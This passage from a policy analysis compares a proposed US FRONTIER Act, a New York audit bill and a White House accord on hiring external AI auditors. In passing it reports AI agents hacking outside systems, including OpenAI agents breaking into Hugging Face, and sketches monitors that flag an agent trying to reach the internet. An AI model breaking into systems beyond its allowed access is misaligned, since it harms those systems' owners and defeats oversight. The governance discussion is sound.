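The bill does much less about a serious weakness that is not yet an emergency. A developer could receive a report that its safeguards are inadequate, promise little in reply and keep selling the model. The Under Secretary's regulations might require corrections in some circumstances, but the bill itself sets no penalty for falling below the acceptable level. Fathom, which otherwise praises the bill, asks for more tools to make companies fix such weaknesses early. OpenAI has also asked Congress for evaluation gates before a model's release, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before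 it adjourns*. The FRONTIER Act does not make release depend on an IVO's approval.

### Redactions and records

The public copy of an IVO's report may omit only what the developer reasonably needs to remove to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, its methods of preventing risk, public safety, national security or personal privacy. The developer must describe and justify each redaction. The Attorney General or a participating state attorney general who considers a redaction too broad can ask the Under Secretary to review it, and the Under Secretary must decide within 30 days. Because the Under Secretary would already have the full report, a developer would have difficulty justifying the removal of an unwelcome finding by falsely claiming that it contained dangerous biological information.

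Both the developer and the IVO must keep the unredacted report and its supporting materials for at least five years after the assessment, so the IVO would still have a copy if the developer destroyed its own. If the IVO may not remove certain logs from the developer's building, the two would have to agree on how the IVO can keep them.

An IVO that breaks this rule can lose its licence. But the bill's list of violations that carry penalties for developers omits record-keeping, as the Illinois list does. The Attorney General could ask a court to order a developer to comply, but the order would be of little use once the records are gone.

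### New York's accredited verifiers

The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), which Senator Gounardes introduced in May, would add a yearly compliance audit to the state's RAISE Act. A "third party verifier" would report on whether a large developer had followed its framework and list every deviation, whereas the Illinois auditor has to report only material ones.

The verifier would also report where the framework is too vague to audit, whether the developer's redactions of its published documents comply with the law, and whether its statements to the public or officials conflict with the verifier's findings. The Illinois Act leaves these subjects to the developer or mentions them only in part. A developer that promised very little could still pass, but the report would have to point out any vague promises.

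Developers would be free to choose any verifier until the end of 2028, provided that neither had a financial stake in the other. From 1 January 2029, they would have to use one accredited by the state office that administers the Act. The office would have to write the rules by 1 July 2028. To gain accreditation, a verifier would need staff with expertise in corporate compliance and frontier model safety, and ways of dealing with conflicts of interest. The office could withdraw accreditation and could bar a verifier's employees from joining a frontier developer for a time after they leave.

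This sequence would let audits begin before the state knew exactly whom to approve. It also leaves a small gap, because the clause banning financial stakes covers only the years before 2029. The accreditation rules would have to repeat the ban for it to continue.

The verifier would see everything the developer had sent to the state, unredacted versions of its published documents, and any other materials "reasonably necessary" for the work. The office would define the required access more precisely in regulations, which it would review every year. That should prevent some of the access disputes that are likely in Illinois.

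The verifier would publish a summary within 60 days of completing the report, so the developer could not choose which findings to emphasise. The developer would have 15 days to link to the summary, which could not reveal trade secrets or endanger security. Unlike in Illinois and under the federal bill, the public would not get a redacted copy of the report itself.

The developer would keep the report for at least five years and show the full text to the office or the state attorney general on request. The bill does not mention work papers.

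### One report under both bills

Suppose both bills were in force and a very large developer received an IVO's assessment and a New York verifier's report on 1 October 2028, the day each was completed. If everyone used all the time allowed, the dates would be:

| Step | FRONTIER Act assessment | New York bill |
|---|---|---|
| Officials can read the full text | 1 October 2028 | On request |
| Developer replies to the recommendations | 15 October | Not required |
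| IVO gives its opinion on the reply | 22 October | Not required |
| Developer reports to the Under Secretary | 31 October | Not required |
| Public sees a summary | 31 October, from the developer, with a redacted report | 30 November, from the verifier, with a link from the developer by 15 December |
| Next report | By 1 April 2029 | In 2029, from an accredited verifier |
| End of the minimum period for keeping the report | 1 October 2033 | 1 October 2033 |
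| End of the minimum period for keeping supporting materials | 1 October 2033 | No such period |

The New York bill does not specify when its five years begin, so the table counts from the day the verifier completed the report.

Suppose that on 1 February 2029 the IVO determined that a new jailbreak had invalidated its favourable finding. Its supplemental report would be due by 8 February, the developer's reply by 15 February and the IVO's opinion by 22 February. The Under Secretary would have both by 1 March. If the IVO also determined on 1 February that the danger was imminent, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce by 4 February.

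If an accident in 2031 raised questions about a 2028 audit, federal investigators could find out which logs the IVO had read. New York's investigators would have the verifier's report but perhaps not the evidence behind it. If the accident happened in 2034, neither bill would guarantee investigators any records from that audit. California's ten-year rule for registered auditors is more useful when harm may take years to appear.

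### Developers would choose and pay their IVOs

AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them, which gives an IVO a financial reason to be lenient. The Gujarat experiment supports this concern, since auditors reported much more truthfully once plants could no longer choose or pay them. The bill prohibits financial ties and result-based fees for compliance auditors but leaves such conflicts for IVOs to the Under Secretary's regulations. It also does not limit how long an IVO can work for the same developer.

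King replies that IVOs would compete on their track records, because no developer wants a verifier with a reputation for being slow, incompetent or expensive. This argument is weak, because the quickest and cheapest verifier may be the one that checks least carefully. His better argument is that an IVO that does biased or shoddy work can lose its licence, and with it the whole business. Fathom likewise relies on the government's power to revoke a verifier's licence when its work proves inadequate.

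But officials have to discover the bad work first, and years may pass without an accident that exposes it. The bill partly addresses this by letting the Under Secretary order extra assessments at any time to reproduce or validate earlier findings. It allows, but does not require, the Under Secretary to send a different IVO to repeat a random sample of assessments, which would work much like Gujarat's back-checks.

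AI Frontiers would instead make developers buy liability insurance. Insurers would then have a reason to be strict when they judge a developer's safeguards, because their own capital would be at risk. But an insurer can lose no more than it owns, and a large enough disaster would cost far more than that. Insurers would also need experts to inspect developers, and those experts would probably come from the same small group.

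### Finding enough independent experts

An IVO must be independent of the whole AI industry, not only of the company that hires it. King expects former engineers from the major AI companies, insurance industry veterans and experts from government AI safety institutes to set up IVOs. But many of the engineers may own shares in their former employers, and an IVO would earn much of its income from the developers it assesses. The regulations would therefore have to set limits on both.

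The sponsors' main answer is that the bill would affect few companies. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes Representative Scott Franklin describing the bill as covering only "the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models. A few IVOs could then do all the work, but they would hardly form the competitive market that Fathom and King rely on to keep standards high.

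The assessments also couldn't start until the Under Secretary had licensed an IVO with the capacity to take on work. Developers would then have a year to hire one. This avoids requiring developers to hire an IVO before one is available, but a shortage of qualified applicants could delay the assessments indefinitely. The Government Accountability Office, a federal audit agency, would report to Congress every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence.

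The licensing office may be another bottleneck. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues that the bill gives the Under Secretary many duties but hardly establishes an office to carry them out. The post appears in a definition, which specifies only that the Secretary of Commerce appoints the official. The bill would charge developers fees to cover their registration, but it provides no budget for licensing IVOs or reading their reports. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI. King wants Congress to fund CAISI even if it has no role in licensing, so that it can supply testing methods.

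### Immunity for IVOs

The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed IVOs from almost every lawsuit over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by an IVO's wilful misconduct, which the bill defines as in the law that shields makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. Under that definition, the IVO must have acted intentionally for a wrongful purpose, known that it had no justification, and ignored a risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh any benefit.

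The victim would need clear and convincing evidence of this. She could demand the IVO's documents only after the court had ruled on the IVO's request to dismiss the case, or the IVO's chance to make one had passed. An IVO that had followed the Act and the Under Secretary's rules would win automatically.

If an IVO carelessly misreads a developer's test logs and approves its safeguards, and the model then helps someone release a pathogen that kills 60 people, the victims' families could sue the developer but not the IVO. If an IVO takes a bribe to approve a model that later carries out a cyberattack, costing businesses $3 billion but injuring nobody, the businesses could not recover their losses from the IVO because the exception does not cover property. Investors, by contrast, can sue accountants who approve false accounts.

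The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) does not mention the immunity. A plausible reason for granting it is that a specialist group of METR's size could never pay for a billion-dollar disaster and might find no insurer to cover it. Without protection, the few qualified groups might not apply for a licence.

That is a reason to limit an IVO's liability, but not to remove it entirely, even in cases of bribery. Congress could cap the damages for carelessness, require IVOs to carry insurance up to the cap, and leave them fully liable for deliberate wrongdoing. As drafted, the bill relies almost entirely on the threat of losing the licence to deter misconduct, since it also sets no fine for an IVO that knowingly misrepresents its findings.

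SB 813 and the Connecticut pilot offer legal benefits to developers that volunteer for assessment. The FRONTIER Act protects the assessor but gives the developer no such benefit, so victims keep their claims against the developer. The New York bill contains neither immunity nor penalties for verifiers. A victim could try to sue a verifier under ordinary law, but a court would first have to decide whether the verifier owed any duty to people outside its contract with the developer.

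### Replacing state law

The FRONTIER Act would prohibit states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still regulate how people and companies use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. The ban is narrower than the one in the June draft, which covered any state law specifically about AI development. But it has no end date, while the earlier ban would have expired after three years.

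It is unclear which laws count as "new". King describes the provision as applying to new state rules, which might leave the Illinois Act of 2026 in place. The sponsors' summary says it targets the existing California, New York and Illinois laws. The bill prohibits states from enforcing such obligations as well as adopting them, which supports the sponsors' reading. New York's S. 10373 would probably be blocked on either reading.

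The ban on state rules would begin as soon as the Act became law, before the federal audits began. If Congress passed the same text on 1 July 2027, Illinois could not enforce its audit requirement in January 2028, and developers would have until July 2028 to hire a federal compliance auditor. The licensing rules would be due in late December 2027. Even if the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO that week, very large developers could wait until late December 2028 to hire one. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping each state duty in force until the corresponding federal duty begins.

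Obernolte and Trahan argue that a single national standard gives developers clear rules and prevents a patchwork of state laws. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, made a related argument, writing that federal policymakers can set consistent standards for assessors' qualifications, security and access to highly sensitive information (MLex, 2026). He also accepted that California could help set the rules while Congress did not act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI is supporting a federal requirement for outside assessment for the first time, but the company supports only parts of the bill.

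The case for one national system is strongest for licensing, because a dozen states could otherwise compete for the same few experts and send them all to the same developer. It is weaker for transparency, since existing state laws closely resemble one another. The bill would also benefit states by letting their attorneys general opt in to receive IVOs' reports and sue developers for federal penalties. The Illinois attorney general might then see more of a developer's assessment than Illinois law now allows.

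Some critics of the June draft view the new bill more favorably. King quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who had called the draft "net-negative as written" but called its successor "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode called the new bill "meaningfully better".

### Where the bills stand

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science, Space, and Technology Committee on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action in early September. Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted a committee to amend and vote on it that month, and he hoped to add rules on containing AI systems after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared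 Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

In New York, S. 10373 went to the Senate's Committee on Internet and Technology in May. An identical bill in the New York State Assembly, *A. 11636* (2026), went to that chamber's Committee on Science and Technology on 29 July. The state's two-year legislative session also ends this year, so supporters would have to introduce the bills again in January. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, quoted by MLex, doubts that the threat of a federal ban will deter the states and expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

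## The White House accord and its promise of external auditors

While Congress considered licensing AI auditors, six companies voluntarily promised President Trump to hire auditors. Trump and the companies' leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026).

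### What the companies signed

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. The White House's later list of the companies has SpaceX instead of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

The text, which fits on one page, asks each company for "four layers of controls and audits". Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the wording:

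1. The company sets up "robust internal controls to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models". These apply in training and in deployment, to areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company also ensures that its models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. It must "empower an internal team" to make sure that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
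3. It must "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
4. It designates an "independent committee of the board of directors". The auditors and the teams that run the controls report to this committee, which must see that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices. They accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and committed to the four layers whether or not that happens.

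The accord creates no legal duty and sets no penalty. It also originally had no deadlines.

### The December deadlines

In early October, Trump named four officials to lead a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who ran the SEC from 2017 to 2020. The task force has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, so it has to persuade the companies to act. On 3 December it agreed a timetable with all six, which the White House published that evening on X. Stan lists the commitments:

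| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a dated roadmap for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent board committee meet and review compliance |

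Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report by the news site Semafor that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". The meeting does give outsiders dates to ask about, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could sign a contract on 31 December and have no report a year later.

The timetable is also short for a company that had not already begun looking for an auditor. There were 19 working days between the meeting and the end of the year, not counting Christmas Day. The EU's Code of Practice suggests 20 for a public call for evaluators. But the companies had known since September that they would need an auditor, and several already worked with outside evaluators.

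The order of the deadlines may cause more trouble. Each company has to hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, and possibly before the board committee has met to review compliance. Unlike the American rules for company accounts, the accord does not require the committee to choose the auditor. It also does not specify who decides what the auditor examines. If the committee is not yet working, management will probably make both decisions.

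An auditor who arrives in December could warn the company that a draft standard is too vague to test. But if she helps write it, she will later have to judge her own work.

### What "operating as intended" asks of an auditor

The external auditor has to establish whether the controls work as the developer intended, and the developer decides what that means. Suppose a developer has software that should alert staff when an AI agent under test tries to reach the internet. The auditor stages 100 attempts, and the software catches 90. The control passes if the developer's standard requires at least 85 and fails if it requires 95. If the developer never wrote down a figure, the auditor has nothing to compare the result with.

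The standards due in January may supply such figures, but they will be the company's own, so the assessment resembles a compliance audit. An adequacy assessor would also ask whether missing ten attempts in 100 is acceptable, and whether the agent should have been on an internet-connected machine.

Hacking may be an exception. The accord asks companies only to monitor their models for biological and chemical threats, but it asks them to ensure that the models do not break into other systems. An auditor can check that result against events. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed such incidents before they signed. If another happened during the audit period, the auditor could hardly report that every control had worked.

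### The four questions

Most of what an auditor would need to know before starting is left to the company that hires her:

| Question | What the accord specifies | What each company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Who may audit? | An "independent external auditor or evaluator" | The expertise required, the fee, and what other business the auditor may do with the company |
| What may they see? | Nothing beyond the subject of the assessment | Access to models, documents, systems and staff |
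| What must be kept, and for how long? | Nothing | Whether anyone keeps the report and the evidence behind it |
| What must be reported, and to whom? | The auditor reports to the board committee | Whether customers, the public or the government see anything, and with what redactions |

The auditor can reasonably argue that she cannot assess monitoring "during training" without seeing how the company trains its models, but she has no legal right to that access. If the company refuses, she can narrow her conclusion or resign, and neither she nor the company has to tell anyone else.

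The accord's lack of terms on record retention could matter as soon as the next serious incident. Investigators would want to know which controls the auditor had tested and what she had reported to the board, but her file may no longer exist unless the contract or her profession's rules required her to keep it. California's ten-year retention rule, which begins in 2029 and is tied to compliance with state law, probably would not cover an audit done only to honour the accord.

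The lack of guaranteed publication is the gap hardest to reconcile with the accord's purpose. The signatories wrote that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but only the board committee is sure to receive a report. A developer could announce that an independent auditor had examined its controls and withhold the findings. If it falsely described an unfavourable audit as clean, it might break California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the ban does not help if the developer says nothing about the result.

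### Who could do the work

Each company promised to hire an auditor by the end of the year, but the published commitments do not require it to name the auditor. The roadmap for technical controls is the only item the companies have to announce. The public may therefore have to rely on the companies or the White House to learn who the auditors are and whether every company met the deadline.

The accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" would cover both an accounting firm that reviews procedures and a specialist group that tests models. METR, which has already examined non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, would fit the description of an independent external evaluator. But a short test of a model, like the one METR ran on Claude Opus 5.5, would not establish whether the company's controls worked. The December list mentions only an "external auditor", and it is unclear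 whether the narrower wording is deliberate.

Companies can also buy something close to a ready-made product. The American accountants' institute (AICPA) and AIUC, which runs a certification scheme for AI agents, recently announced a joint offering. It combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls in areas such as security, with technical tests of agents that the assessors repeat every quarter. The retesting is valuable because agents change often. The accord also covers the controls a developer applies while training a model, and tests of finished agents would reveal less about those.

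### The case for a voluntary start

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the agreement "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". He defended leaving the work to developers by telling reporters that the models are so complex that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models", as Duball quotes him. He expects the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to catch people who misuse the models.

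Complexity is a good reason to want experts who know the models well. But that argument fits poorly with the accord, whose third layer requires outsiders to examine each company's controls. METR's work suggests that outsiders can learn a lot if the company cooperates.

House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that legislation struggles to keep up. He told reporters that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier report by the House's AI task force, and that consensus was "elusive". His argument is a reason against writing particular tests into a statute, but a weak one against requiring auditors to keep their evidence or disclose who pays them.

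David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated the accord as complete and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Two of the executives who signed it were more cautious. Zuckerberg said the idea was that "this isn't the only thing we will ever do". Amodei, who has campaigned for slower development, also called the accord a start and said ways of dealing with AI's "very real risks" were still under discussion. Huang saw no conflict between safety and innovation and said that "safety is how trust is earned".

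Londono wrote *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but one that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

The best argument for the accord is speed. Illinois will not require an audit until 2028, and the federal bill may never pass. If the six companies keep their word, auditors will have a year to learn which documents they need and how long an audit takes before any law requires one. Others can learn from that year only if the companies or their auditors publish some of their findings.

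On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal security warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The second and fourth layers also address this kind of failure. An internal team with direct access to an independent board committee could have taken such a warning to the committee. An outside auditor might also have found the warning if she could read the relevant emails.

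### Who checks the auditors?

The most detailed criticism comes from Avani Desai (2026), who wants more auditing. In *Schellman CEO*, she objects that the accord calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified to do them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could then meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter requirements would probably bring it business.

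Desai describes a firm that agrees to a narrow scope, tests within it and issues a favourable report. If the main risks lay outside the scope, customers may mistake the report for an endorsement of the whole system. If the firm also helped to design the controls, it has a reason to approve them. Nothing in the accord prevents either problem. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before the work begins, published methods, and an independent body that reviews the quality of the assessments. She adds that smaller developers must be able to afford whatever the industry adopts.

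State officials found possible violations in New York City's hiring-tool audits, whose auditors also needed no approval, and this supports her criticism. Her commercial interest is a better reason to be cautious about the remedy than to dismiss the criticism, because today's accredited certification does not require anyone to test a frontier model. A related difficulty, which Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, is that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

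The industry may write the missing rules itself. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton may permit industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. American stockbrokers answer to such a body, which can fine or expel them, but it has a basis in statute and the SEC supervises it. An AI body without a statutory basis or government supervision would depend on developers' willingness to discipline one another. Accounting firms' reviews of one another did not expose the problems at Andersen.

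Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center does not think better auditors would be enough. He told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce the risks. An auditor can report that a company skipped a safeguard to keep up with a rival, but the accord gives her no power to penalize the company for it.

### The blocked Senate bill

Trump still opposes federal legislation, and Congress has made little progress without him. On the morning of the signing, Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November elections.

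Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, had a bill that would have made safety reviews mandatory, but a Republican objection blocked it that week, according to Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (2026). Warner has promised to keep pushing for it. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, three days after the companies' deadline for hiring auditors, he will have to reintroduce it.
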